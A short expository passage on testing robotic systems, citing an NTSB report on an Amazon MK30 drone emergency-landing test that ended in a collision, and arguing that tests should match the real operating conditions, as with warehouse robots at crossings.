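Real hardware needs narrow tests too, because an accident during testing is likely to do less harm than one at a customer's home. In February 2025, Amazon tested its MK30 drone's emergency landing software with both kinds of hazard at once. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The report classes the outcome as a collision with terrain or an object and records substantial damage but no injuries.

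The reply is weaker when the test is harder than the job. A policy that fails among 1,024 robots in a small square may still be adequate for a warehouse whose traffic system never lets more than three robots near a crossing. For that warehouse, a test with three robots, a realistic crossing and one late-braking robot would be more useful than one with a larger crowd.
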